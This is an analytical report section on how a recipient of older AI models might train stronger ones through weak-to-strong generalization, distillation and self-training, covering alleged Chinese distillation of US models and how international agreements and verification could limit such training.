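### Knowledge the student already has

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) examines whether complementary knowledge explains how a student with 60% accuracy and a teacher with 70% can produce a model with 75%. Suppose that, out of 100 questions, the teacher can answer 70 and the student 60, with 45 in common. Together they can answer 85, so 75 is possible. If the teacher could answer all 60 that the student can, together they could answer only 70.

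The best-known experiment on this comes from OpenAI. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, wanted to know whether people could supervise models more capable than themselves, and used weak models as stand-ins for the people. They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. They also fine-tuned the large model on correct labels to see how well it could do. Their measure was the share of the gap that the weak labels recovered:

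(student with weak labels − teacher) / (student with correct labels − teacher)

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 70% with weak labels and 80% with correct ones, the weak labels recovered half the gap.

The results varied by task:

- On 22 sets of language questions, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap with a teacher at the level of GPT-2, a model from 2019. For the smallest teacher and largest student, the median was about 25%. It rose to nearly 80% when the training also rewarded the student for confidence in its own answers, even where they contradicted the teacher's.
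- On chess puzzles, students recovered almost nothing from the smallest teachers but sometimes over 40% from teachers close to their own size. Passing the labels through a chain of intermediate models helped.
- When the task was to predict which of two ChatGPT answers people would prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%.

The last result is discouraging for a recipient that wants to train a judge for open-ended work, which it has no other way to check. With much weaker teachers, accuracy also tended to rise and then fall as the student learned the teacher's mistakes. On the language questions, stopping training when accuracy peaked would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap, but finding the peak required correct labels.

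The measure compares the student with its teacher rather than with its own ability before training. On seven of the language tasks, Burns and colleagues also gave models five correctly labelled examples in the prompt. For the largest models, this often worked about as well as fine-tuning on correct labels. A recipient could write five examples itself, so the weak teacher may have contributed little that was hard to get without it.

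Burns and colleagues write that the teacher's job is to "elicit what the strong model already knows". They warn that this may have been artificially easy in their experiments because the models' training text already included examples of people performing such tasks. *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation* (2026) cites a mathematical analysis that similarly concludes that, in simple networks, weak supervision brings out features the strong model learned in pre-training.

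This kind of training can therefore bring out abilities that a recipient's base model already has. If that were enough to match the frontier models that weren't shared, the recipient would already have had most of what the agreement was meant to withhold.

### Learning from the difference between two weak answers

Preference tuning trains a model on pairs of answers to the same question, making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) took the preferred answers from a weak model and the rejected ones from a smaller, even weaker model. They assumed the larger model's answer was better, without checking each pair.

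The student was Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model with 8 billion weights that had been fine-tuned but not preference-tuned. The scores are averages over 11 tests.

| Source of preferred and rejected answers | Score of the preferred model | Student's score |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B and 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B and 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B and 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
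| Much stronger models, ranked by GPT-4o | – | 63.0 |

Training on output from the best pair of small models worked as well as training on the original data, for which GPT-4o's rankings alone cost about $10,000. But some of the gain could have come from learning from a stronger model, because the 3B Qwen model scored 63.1 on a mathematics test where the student began at 31.2 and finished at 42.6. The Llama pair gives clearer evidence that a weaker model's output can help. On the school math problems in GSM8K, the 3B Llama model scored 75.7, slightly below the student's initial 76.0, yet the student rose to 81.5.

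Other experiments tested whether the contrast between paired answers mattered. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct only on weaker models' preferred answers lowered its average score from 63.9 to 56.1, while preference tuning on the full pairs raised it to 64.5. Training the model to prefer its own answers over those of a smaller Llama model raised the average to 64.3, and reversing the preference lowered it to 63.2. The direction of the contrast therefore matters, but the gains were at most 0.6 points. This Llama model had already been fully post-trained, which probably left less for the method to add than in Tülu's case.

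Training on a contrast can also push the student too far in the preferred direction. In a test of style, a model that normally wrote about six bold headings per answer was trained to prefer answers with three headings over answers with two. It then wrote 81, turning nearly every word into a heading. Not every contrast helps. Training Tülu to prefer answers from a 72-billion-weight Qwen model over those from the 32-billion or 14-billion version made it worse, perhaps because the training also made good rejected answers less likely.

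Geng and colleagues prove a version of the idea for a classifier with a flat boundary. Let α₀ measure how closely the student's boundary matches the true one, with 1 for a perfect match, and let α_c and α_r do the same for the preferred and rejected teachers. With enough dimensions and the right amount of training, the student is very likely to improve if

(α_c − α_r)(1 − α₀²) > α₀ × overlap

where the overlap measures how far the difference between the teachers points in the same direction as the student's own errors. Both teachers can be worse than the student. With many dimensions, unrelated errors rarely line up, so the overlap is usually small. But the factor (1 − α₀²) shrinks as the student improves. It is 0.64 for a student with 70% accuracy, 0.19 at 86% and 0.02 at 95%, so a strong student gets much less from the same pair of teachers.

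The method needs only text, so a recipient could use the served model's answers as the preferred ones and a small open model's as the rejected ones. The recipient doesn't need a checker, but does need a good reason to think one set of answers is better.

### More attempts for the same computing power

A weaker model usually takes less computing power to run, so a recipient can draw more answers from it. In *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better*, Bansal, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) compared two Google models, Gemma2-9B and the three times larger Gemma2-27B, on competition mathematics problems. With the same computing power, the smaller model could write three solutions for every one from the larger model. The researchers used an answer key to remove solutions with wrong final answers.

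When the smaller model made three attempts at each problem and the larger model made one, the smaller model solved 11% more problems at least once and produced 86% more distinct correct solutions per problem. With 30 attempts against ten, it solved 6% more problems and produced 125% more distinct correct solutions. In a hand check of 50 solutions from each model, the smaller model also reached right answers through faulty reasoning 7% more often.

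The researchers then fine-tuned the larger model on each set of solutions. At the lower budget, it scored 5.8% higher in relative terms when trained on the smaller model's solutions than when trained on its own. At the larger budget, it scored 4.3% higher. The faulty reasoning didn't seem to carry over, since both versions reasoned wrongly about equally often. The two versions also scored nearly the same on a related test of whether the skill transferred.

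This experiment compares the weak model's data with data the student could have written itself, which is the control a recipient would most want. The weak model's data were slightly better, but only because each solution took less compute to generate, so the weak model could write more of them. When both models wrote the same number of solutions, the student's data were better.

The result also depended on having an answer key. Without filtering, more than 65% of the Gemma solutions had wrong final answers, and the larger model's data gave slightly better results. The larger model's data also did slightly better when language models did the filtering, which cut the share of wrong answers to about 25%. But with two commercial Google models, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Pro, the Flash data trained better models even without an answer key. At 2024 prices, 35 Flash solutions cost as much as one from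 Pro. Bansal and colleagues conclude that, without correct answers, the better choice depends on the models involved.

### Transferring what reinforcement learning changed

In *on-policy distillation*, the student generates an answer, and the teacher computes next-token probabilities at each position in it. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The student gets feedback on every token it generates, but it is still trained to match the teacher.

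Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation*, changed the target. Their method, W2S-OPD, compares a small model before and after reinforcement learning and applies the same change to the larger student. For each possible next token, the target probability is proportional to

student's original probability × (small model's probability after / before)^*α*

where *α* sets the strength of the change. If *α* is 1 and reinforcement learning doubled the small model's probability of some token, the method doubles the student's original probability too, before rescaling so that all the probabilities add up to 1.

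The score of the student, Qwen3-8B, rose from 17.0% to 51.8% on four sets of competition mathematics problems. The 4-billion-parameter teacher scored 48.8%, and ordinary on-policy distillation raised the student's score to only 46.5%. In programming, the student's score rose from 57.6% to 60.9%, just below the teacher's 61.5%.

The teacher was smaller than the student, but it was far better at mathematics than the untrained student because it had already been through 500 steps of reinforcement learning on problems with known answers. The student's own training used no checker, but the student benefited indirectly from the one used to train the teacher. Yu and colleagues didn't run reinforcement learning directly on the student, so their results don't show whether it would have done just as well that way, without the teacher.

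Two other versions used no specially trained teacher. One contrasted the ordinary 4-billion-weight model with a 0.6-billion-weight model. Both models were weaker than the student, but this raised the student's mathematics score by 6.0 points to 23.0%. The other contrasted a single small model's behavior when given correct hints and when given incorrect ones. It added 1.4 points but needed reference solutions.

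Park, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation*, kept the checker in the student's training. Their method, OPRD, starts from the update *g* that reinforcement learning would make to the student's token scores. It then finds the direction *d* in which reinforcement learning had changed the small teacher, and strengthens the part of *g* that lies along it:

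new update = *g* + λ(*d* · *g*)*d*

With λ at its usual value of 0.5, that part becomes 1.5 times as large. If the checker's verdicts push the student the opposite way from the teacher, the method strengthens that push too, though only gradually at first. If the verdicts give no update, *g* is zero and the teacher has no effect.

Park and colleagues also ran the missing control, in which they trained the student alone with reinforcement learning. The table compares methods for training 8-billion-weight students with 4-billion-weight teachers. Scores are averages over the 2024 AIME and two kinds of puzzle, and the teachers averaged 44.0. Direct-OPD, described in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026), rewards the student for following the change in the teacher.

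| Training method | What the teacher supplies | What the checker judges | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 13.2 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | Nothing | Student's attempts | 45.4 |
| On-policy distillation | Token probabilities | Nothing | 45.7 |
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's correct solutions | Text | Teacher's attempts | 48.6 |
| Reinforcement learning with the teacher's attempts mixed in | Attempts | Both models' attempts | 54.2 |
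| Direct-OPD | Probabilities before and after | Nothing | 37.8 |
| W2S-OPD | Probabilities before and after | Nothing | 49.2 |
| OPRD | Probabilities before and after | Student's attempts | 60.8 |

Much of the teacher's contribution was speed. Each trained student's score is an average over five points during training, so a fast method scores well even if a slower one later catches up. The researchers deliberately chose teachers weak enough that reinforcement learning alone took the students past them by the end of training, but OPRD reached the teacher's level with 33% to 67% fewer updates. On three further kinds of puzzle, OPRD quickly reached the level at which reinforcement learning alone eventually stopped improving.

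A weaker teacher may do more than speed up training. On Knights and Knaves puzzles, a teacher that solved only 29% helped a student reach about 88%, well above reinforcement learning alone in a run of the same length. A longer run might have narrowed the difference.

The students' starting scores also understate their ability. Qwen3-8B has a "thinking" mode for long reasoning, which both teams switched off. Park and colleagues noticed that training could restore some of this reasoning just by making answers longer, causing sudden jumps in the score. This could explain part of the gains in both mathematics experiments, including the 6.0 points from two weaker models. Park and colleagues therefore repeated the mathematics test on base models, where the effect is smaller, and OPRD still learned faster than the alternatives.

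The comparisons count only the student's training updates, not the teacher's. For the programming test, the teacher had 435 updates and the student 150. A recipient wouldn't have to train the teacher if the served model were already trained. But W2S-OPD and OPRD need token probabilities from two versions of the teacher, so the finished model's text wouldn't be enough. *Inference-Time Weak-to-Strong Transfer for Efficient Distillation* (2026) notes that the formula for combining the models also assumes they share a token vocabulary. A recipient with only text and a checker could still fine-tune on the served model's correct solutions, a method that scored about three points higher than reinforcement learning alone in the table.

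Many recipients will have a base model smaller than the served model. Park and colleagues also tested this case, with an 8-billion-weight teacher that scored 52.3% on the 2024 AIME and a 1.7-billion-weight student that started at 10.0%. The student averaged 18.9% during training with reinforcement learning alone, 29.8% with on-policy distillation and 33.6% with OPRD. Learning from the teacher helped the student much more than reinforcement learning alone, but the student still scored far below the teacher.

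Another small student failed so many Knights and Knaves puzzles that the checker's results were usually all the same, which left OPRD little to strengthen. The student stayed below 20% with OPRD but reached 40.5% with on-policy distillation, which used no checker. Park and colleagues suggest first training such a student briefly by imitation, so that it succeeds often enough to learn from the checker.

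## What happened at companies that trained on other companies' models

In lab experiments, small models sometimes outperform the weaker models whose output they were trained on. The closest thing to a full-scale test involves several AI developers in China, which US companies and government agencies accuse of training on the output of American models. A recipient of older models would want to know whether any of the resulting models outperformed the model it was trained on, and whether any outperformed the best model of its day.

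By late 2026, several Chinese models had outperformed older American models whose outputs their developers had allegedly used for training. On particular tasks, a few had also beaten newer models allegedly used this way, but none had surpassed the best American models overall.

### The accusations

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese developers of training on its Claude models' answers. Anthropic counted more than 13 million exchanges with MiniMax, 3.4 million with Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, and 150,000 with DeepSeek. Most concerned programming, reasoning and software tool use. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers for reinforcement learning. Anthropic argued that such companies' progress depends "in significant part" on what they extract.

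In June, Anthropic attributed another 28.8 million exchanges to operators linked to Alibaba, according to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026) by the American think tank SCSP. SCSP treats all these counts as allegations.

In September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI also named StepFun and Z.ai, the maker of the GLM models, in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They called distillation the "critical core" of how these companies develop AI. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and a second House committee concluded more cautiously that "much" of China's apparent progress rests on extracted capabilities.

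The agencies also name the American models each company used, but some of the dates don't fit. They list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek used by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. R1 came out in January 2025, and both American models came out after mid-2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models.

### Students and teachers compared

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score, on which GPT-5 gets 150. The table compares four Chinese models with American models on the agencies' list. The scores for Kimi K3 and Anthropic's Fable 5 come from SCSP, and the score for o1 comes from Epoch AI's record of the frontier.

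| Chinese model | Score | Alleged teachers it passed | Alleged teacher still ahead | Leading US model at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 139.3 | GPT-4o (129.8) | – | o1 (142.7) |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, November 2025 | 145.1 | GPT-4o (129.8), Claude Opus 4.1 (143.8) | GPT-5 Pro (150.3) | GPT-5 Pro (150.3) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, December 2025 | 144.6 | Claude Sonnet 4 (142.3), Claude Opus 4.1 (143.8) | GPT-5 (150.0) | Gemini 3 Pro (154.0) |
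| Kimi K3, July 2026 | 158 | GPT-5 (150.0) | Fable 5 (163) | Fable 5 (163) |

The leads over Claude Opus 4.1 are within the margin of error. The agencies also list most teachers by company, so some teachers may not have contributed to the model in their row.

Kimi K3 is well ahead of GPT-5, its older teacher, but that lead means little if Moonshot also trained it on the newer Fable 5, as the agencies say. In that case, K3 still trails its best teacher by five points, or about four months at the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year.

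R1 is the best candidate for a model that surpassed its teachers. The only models on DeepSeek's list that existed in January 2025 were GPT-4 and its variants, and R1 beat GPT-4o by almost ten points. But OpenAI had also accused DeepSeek of taking its models' written reasoning, according to *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an article on AI researcher Nathan Lambert's blog, Interconnects. OpenAI's reasoning model at the time, o1, scored three points higher than R1. R1 was also trained by reinforcement learning with answer keys, so its lead over GPT-4o isn't evidence that imitation alone can take a model past its teacher.

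The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs its own tests, some of them unpublished. In April 2026, it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and found it about level with GPT-5, an alleged teacher that was then eight months old (CAISI, 2026). On tests that DeepSeek selected, V4 Pro looked about as good as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. CAISI's result is more reliable because it committed to its tests in advance. On CAISI's scale, V4 Pro was 460 points behind GPT-5.5, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 14 times as high.

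Z.ai's GLM-5.2 shows the same difference between familiar and unfamiliar tests. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model, released in June 2026, about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. The agencies say that Z.ai had trained on GPT-5.5 by mid-2026. On a mathematics test modeled on the AIME, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%, so the test was too easy to separate them. On PortBench, an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and GPT-5.5 scored 78.0%. GPT-5.5 came out only about two months before GLM-5.2, so much of its output may have come too late to help.

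Kimi K3 beat the frontier models of its day at some things. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it came ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at building the visible parts of websites. The blogger scaling01 counted 12 wins over Fable 5 on the 35 tests that Moonshot published (*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, 2026). But Moonshot had left out serious mathematics, and K3 was behind GPT-5.2 Pro, then seven months old, on FrontierMath.

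K3 was also much weaker at hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In *Import AI 465*, Clark (2026) suspected that Moonshot had tuned K3 to the usual tests and somewhat weakened its general ability by doing so. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which competes with Moonshot, but Moonshot itself said that K3 trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall.

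### The White House claim and the GLM models

On April 23, 2026, the White House wrote in a memo that models built by unauthorized distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original" and only appear comparable on selected tests. Lebovic replied a day later, in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (2026), that this was no longer consistently true.

Lebovic's evidence came from ten private tests of whether a model can find and exploit real security flaws, including one that had allowed account takeovers at a major American bank. GLM 5.1, which Z.ai allegedly trained on Claude Opus 4.6, did better than Opus 4.6, as did Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus. The flaws weren't public, so neither company could have trained its model on the answers. The newer Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 still beat GLM 5.1.

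Ten tests in one field are weak evidence, and Opus 4.6's safeguards may have hurt its performance. To avoid this problem, CAISI has some safeguards switched off when it measures what American models can do. If Lebovic didn't do the same, the comparison favored GLM 5.1. CAISI later rated the next model in the series, GLM-5.2, as similar to Opus 4.6 in cybersecurity but significantly worse on PortBench. The White House therefore seems to have been right about overall ability, but wrong to imply that a student model can't surpass its teacher at anything.

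Z.ai's GLM-5.3, released in September, came closest to matching a model that its developer could not freely use, Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview five months earlier and given access only to selected defenders, because the model could build complete cyberattacks on its own. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested GLM-5.3 for Anthropic and found that it had strong abilities of the same kind. This is only one skill, and Z.ai may have trained indirectly on Mythos Preview through Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June and which scaling01 thinks is probably a smaller model distilled from Mythos Preview.

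### The gap in months

Evaluators usually measure the gap by how long ago the best American models were as good as the best Chinese model is now. The result depends heavily on the tests. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, looked only at cybersecurity. scaling01 used Epoch AI's index and Artificial Analysis's index, the second of which gives 58% of its weight to short programming problems and tasks for AI agents. The blogger Zvi made an overall judgment in *On Kimi K3*.

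| Source | Comparison | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best US and Chinese models since 2023 | 7 on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Best closed and open-weight models since January 2026 | 4 on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | about 8 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026, cybersecurity only | 4 to 7 |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, July 2026, Epoch AI's index | 4.4 to 5.3 |
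| scaling01 | Kimi K3, July 2026, Artificial Analysis's index | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Zvi | Kimi K3, July 2026 | at least 4, probably 6 |

A fair estimate is that Chinese models trailed American ones by four to eight months in mid-2026, and by much less in the kinds of programming that everyone tests. A few people put the overall gap lower. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute argued after Kimi K3's release that China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

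These figures understate the gap to the most capable withheld models. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview from late February 2026, while K3 performed at the level of models that scaling01 places between GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro. scaling01 also extended the trend on Epoch AI's index and estimated that Chinese developers would match Mythos Preview overall in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced it.

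The gap in cybersecurity has narrowed. AISI had estimated it at 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. In late November 2026, however, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind under chip controls and a crackdown on distillation. If that happens, it will be hard to tell which measure caused it.

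### How much the American data contributed

*Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, describes three ways a developer with less computing power can compete. It can invent better methods faster than the leaders do, copy the leaders' methods, or train on the output of their models. Only the first offers a chance of overtaking the leaders. The other two mainly help the developer catch up, although it would then need a smaller breakthrough to get ahead.

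Epoch AI guesses that training on a leading company's model output can cut the computing power needed for a broadly capable model several-fold. That would narrow the gap in resources but not close it, since Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. The evidence for the guess is patchy. For example, the open model Olmo 3 outperformed others of its size with a sixth of the training text, but distillation was only part of the reason.

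The amount of data also matters, and it varied widely between companies. Interconnects estimates that MiniMax and Moonshot together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens from Claude, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. That is enough to improve a model meaningfully, since Olmo 3's fine-tuning data came to about 20 billion tokens. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have made a negligible difference to a model like V4.

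Lambert thinks people misunderstand what data from other models does. He explains in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that developers mostly use it early in post-training, to give a model its first examples of a new kind of reasoning. They then do much more work, including filtered sampling and extensive reinforcement learning. This later stage depends on the model's own attempts, which another model's answers can't replace. Lambert expects data from other models to matter less as developers do more reinforcement learning.

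Lambert also disputes the agencies' claim that Moonshot took "significant" Fable 5 data to train Kimi K3. He concludes that Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3, because it came out only 37 days earlier and the US government barred foreigners from using it for part of that time. A late round of fine-tuning might have fitted into those weeks, but Fable 5 can hardly have shaped most of K3's training. If Lambert is right, K3's wins over Fable 5 aren't examples of a student model beating its teacher.

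Beren Millidge, a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, goes further and argues that the large gains come from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and that Chinese developers could replace the data from American models if they lost it. They could pay human experts to write out solutions or, more slowly, start with filtered samples from their own models. He thinks the difficult part is building varied environments and checkers that a model can't cheat, which developers have to do themselves anyway.

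Millidge's main precedent is R1-Zero, which learned without worked solutions but may not be independent of other companies' models. The agencies list V3 among the models that DeepSeek trained on output from American models. If they mean the original V3, the base model that R1-Zero started from may already have been trained on some of that output.

The blog Interconnected, whose author visited most of the leading Chinese developers in 2026, attributes their training on other companies' models to a shortage of good human data. China has no real equivalent of the American companies that pay professionals to write and grade training examples, and one Chinese team that tried local suppliers found the quality poor. The author still expects that losing access to American models would be only a temporary setback, because demand would create such an industry.

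The agencies base their opposite conclusion on the scale and sophistication of the collection. These are good evidence that the companies valued the data, but not of how much their models gained from it. SCSP, which favors stronger protection for American models, concedes that test scores can't separate the effects of Chinese engineering from those of distillation. To measure the contribution directly, someone would have to train two versions of the same model, one with the American output and one without it.

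The two accounts are partly compatible. Training on another model's answers can save a developer months of work in an area where its own model is weak, which would help explain how quickly Chinese models caught up. Reinforcement learning with outside checkers better explains how they passed an older teacher model. Nobody has found a company in this record that overtook the frontier by either route.

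### How a recipient would differ

These companies had much more to work with than another developer's answers. Moonshot's K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, far more than most states could train. Z.ai and MiniMax had less computing power than their American rivals but used more of it for experiments than for their final training runs, according to Epoch AI. They also had researchers who knew how to use the results. Interconnects points out that adding a teacher model's answers often makes the student model unexpectedly worse, and that working out which answers help is a research problem.

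Interconnected notes that Alibaba and ByteDance can also draw on data about what people do in their other products. A ministry that receives a served model may have no similar human data. The record is also selective, because companies that trained on American models' output without success attract little attention.

The recipient would have some advantages over the Chinese companies. It could use the served model openly and at whatever volume the agreement allowed. If it held the weights, it could also train on the model's token probabilities, which the Chinese companies couldn't get from text alone. It could start from a downloaded Chinese open-weight model instead of building its own, though it would have little to learn from a served model that was weaker than the download.

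The most important difference is that the Chinese companies' teachers kept improving. According to Anthropic, when it released a new model during MiniMax's collection, MiniMax switched nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. The agencies name GPT-4o as a source for Kimi K2 and Fable 5 as a source for Kimi K3, a rise of 33 points on Epoch AI's index. If they are right, some of Kimi's progress came from having a better teacher. A recipient that always got models after a fixed delay would get better teachers too, but only after the frontier had moved on.

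## What an agreement can limit by serving only older models

The model that is served determines how good a teacher the recipient has and, if the recipient gets the weights, where its own training starts. Turning that model's output into a better model also takes chips, training problems, ways to check answers, and engineers. An agreement would need separate rules to restrict those, and only some published proposals include them.

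### What the proposals cover

The strictest rules are in a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that wants governments to halt work on superintelligent AI until the risks are under control. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines a "training run" as any process that adjusts a model's parameters, including fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and self-play. The definition therefore covers a recipient's training on a served model's output.

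The draft sets limits by the number of arithmetic operations in a run:

| Operations | Training a new model | Further training of an existing model |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 | No approval needed | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^23 | Inspectors must approve | Inspectors must approve |
| 10^23 to 10^24 | Inspectors must approve | Prohibited |
| Above 10^24 | Prohibited | Prohibited |

Runs that need approval could use only methods on an official list, so the treaty's technical body could allow or exclude particular ways of training on generated data. Existing models get a lower limit because 50 to 100 of them had already used more than 10^24 operations by mid-2025. Many are free to download. Scher and colleagues think governments can't stop people from using those models but can prevent large modifications to them.

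The treaty would halt frontier development everywhere while letting people keep using current models. A recipient could then be using one of the best models in existence, and even a small gain from self-training might give it the best one. If the treaty only delayed access to newer models, the same gain would just leave the recipient less far behind the frontier.

The Centre for the Governance of AI's full report on benefit sharing, by Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), discusses generated data only as a resource for developers, alongside chips and staff. Dennis and colleagues warn that producing good synthetic data requires a powerful model, so developers with the best models could pull further ahead. When they discuss sharing access to models, they cover misuse, cost and poor internet connections, but not what a recipient could train on the models' answers. Their argument implies that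 access to a strong model also gives the recipient a source of training data.

*Sharing the AI windfall* comes closest to proposing an agreement to share only older models. It suggests offering models one to three generations behind the best, through an interface that the owner can slow down or switch off. It also suggests lending computing power that can only run models, or that permits only certain kinds of training, such as training without particular types of data. Such a rule could exclude generated text, though the post doesn't mention this.

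### What else a recipient needs

Dennis and colleagues point out that the resources for developing AI depend on one another, so a large amount of one is of little use without the others. An agreement might therefore limit a recipient's AI development by restricting a single scarce input, if there is one that ordinary users don't also need.

Trainable weights are the easiest thing to withhold. The owner can offer access only through an interface and limit how much customers modify the model. It could also return text without token probabilities, which few ordinary users would miss. That would rule out some of the more efficient kinds of distillation. But without the weights, a recipient has less freedom to adapt the model to local languages and can't run it where the internet is unreliable. The recipient also depends on a supplier that could threaten to cut off access.

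Withholding the served model's weights achieves much less if the recipient can download a similar model. Chinese models, many of them open-weight, trailed the American frontier by only about four to eight months in mid-2026, so a year-old served model might be worse than one the recipient could download for free.

Computing power is harder to restrict selectively, because self-training uses it both to generate rollouts and to update the weights. Generating rollouts looks much like ordinary use. Ord gives the example of a country whose 50 million people each ask ten questions a day. A training set with 32 rollouts for each of 10,000 problems would contain only as many answers as those people receive in 55 seconds. Even if each rollout were 30 times as long as an ordinary answer, the set would match less than half an hour of their traffic. A cap low enough to prevent this would make the service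 useless to the public.

Updating a large model's weights is easier to block. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests limiting how quickly groups of chips can exchange data. For example, 128 chips could communicate quickly within their group but only slowly with the outside world. That would leave enough capacity to send and receive text but not enough to take part efficiently in a large training run spread over many groups. The drawback for ordinary use is that local developers couldn't run large fine-tuning jobs on those chips either.

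Limits on operations, like those in the draft treaty, would affect some projects much more than others. The whole Goedel-Prover project, including generating the proofs, took roughly 7 × 10^21 operations if its chips ran at half their peak speed. It would have needed no approval. Scher and colleagues give totals of about 4 × 10^24 operations for DeepSeek-R1 and 3 × 10^24 for DeepSeek-V3, the model it started from. Even a tenth of the difference would reach the draft's limit for further training of an existing model.

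Those totals imply that about a quarter of the computing power used to train R1 went on training after V3, most of it presumably reinforcement learning. But both totals are rounded, so the true share could be anywhere from almost nothing to more than 40%.

The draft's definitions leave unclear whether the operations that generate rollouts count towards the limits. As a rule of thumb, training on a token takes about three times as many operations as generating it. If a developer trains once on every rollout, generation accounts for about a quarter of all operations. If a filter keeps only one attempt in 100, generation accounts for about 97%. The same limit could therefore be moderately or extremely strict for filtered sampling, depending on whether the negotiators decide to count generation.

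An agreement can do little to limit access to ordinary problems and the tools that check answers to them. Textbooks, exam questions, compilers and the proof checker Lean are already public, and students and programmers need them.

Custom environments are scarcer, and there is a market for them. According to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026), Forbes put the six largest Chinese AI developers' spending with American data-labeling firms at about $500 million a year, an average of about $83 million each. This total includes some reinforcement learning environments, but there is no separate figure for them, so it only suggests an upper limit on what these developers pay American firms for environments.

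A government could forbid its firms to sell environments to a recipient. But an environment for training a model is also a good test of one. A hospital that wants to know whether a model handles patient records safely needs realistic tasks and a way to score the results, which is most of what a developer needs for training. A ban might therefore make ordinary use less safe. It would also be incomplete, because the SPADE experiments showed that a model can write some useful environments itself.

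Even without restrictions, many recipients may lack skilled staff. Dennis and colleagues note that top researchers can earn more than $1 million a year, and that reportedly only a fifth of AI researchers trained in India stayed there in 2022. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps only hundreds are critical to frontier work. Their draft agreement would have governments interview researchers, track where they work and penalize banned research.

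Such measures are better suited to stopping a secret frontier project than a small self-training project. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and Strozzi ran STaR with a model small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. The engineers who could run a small self-training project also adapt models for local hospitals, schools and firms. If an agreement included training programs for these engineers, as some benefit-sharing plans do, it would give recipients some of the skills that self-training requires.

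### Checking training that generates its own data

A limit on training is more useful if other countries can check that a developer is keeping to it. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe one method that relies on repeating small parts of a training run:

1. The developer declares its code and data, along with snapshots of the model's weights saved during training.
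2. An inspector chooses pairs of consecutive snapshots at random.
3. The inspector repeats the training between each pair, on secure equipment that protects the developer's secrets, and checks that the result matches the later snapshot.

A matching result is stronger evidence if the developer couldn't have arranged the data to produce it, so the training data should go through the model in a verifiably random order. Baker and colleagues consider this a powerful safeguard because it defeats any false record that depends on a carefully chosen order.

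Shuffling the data requires having all of it before training begins. In RLVR, the rollouts for step 500 come from the model as it stands after step 499, so they don't exist when the run starts. An inspector also can't shuffle them afterwards and repeat the run, because each batch depends on the model that generated it. Baker and colleagues conclude that a random order is incompatible with this kind of training, and suggest that inspectors might instead verify how the data were generated.

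The problem should be smaller for methods like ReST-EM, which update the model only between rounds. These methods collect all of a round's accepted solutions before the next training step, so an inspector could have the solutions shuffled within each round, but the rounds would have to stay in order.

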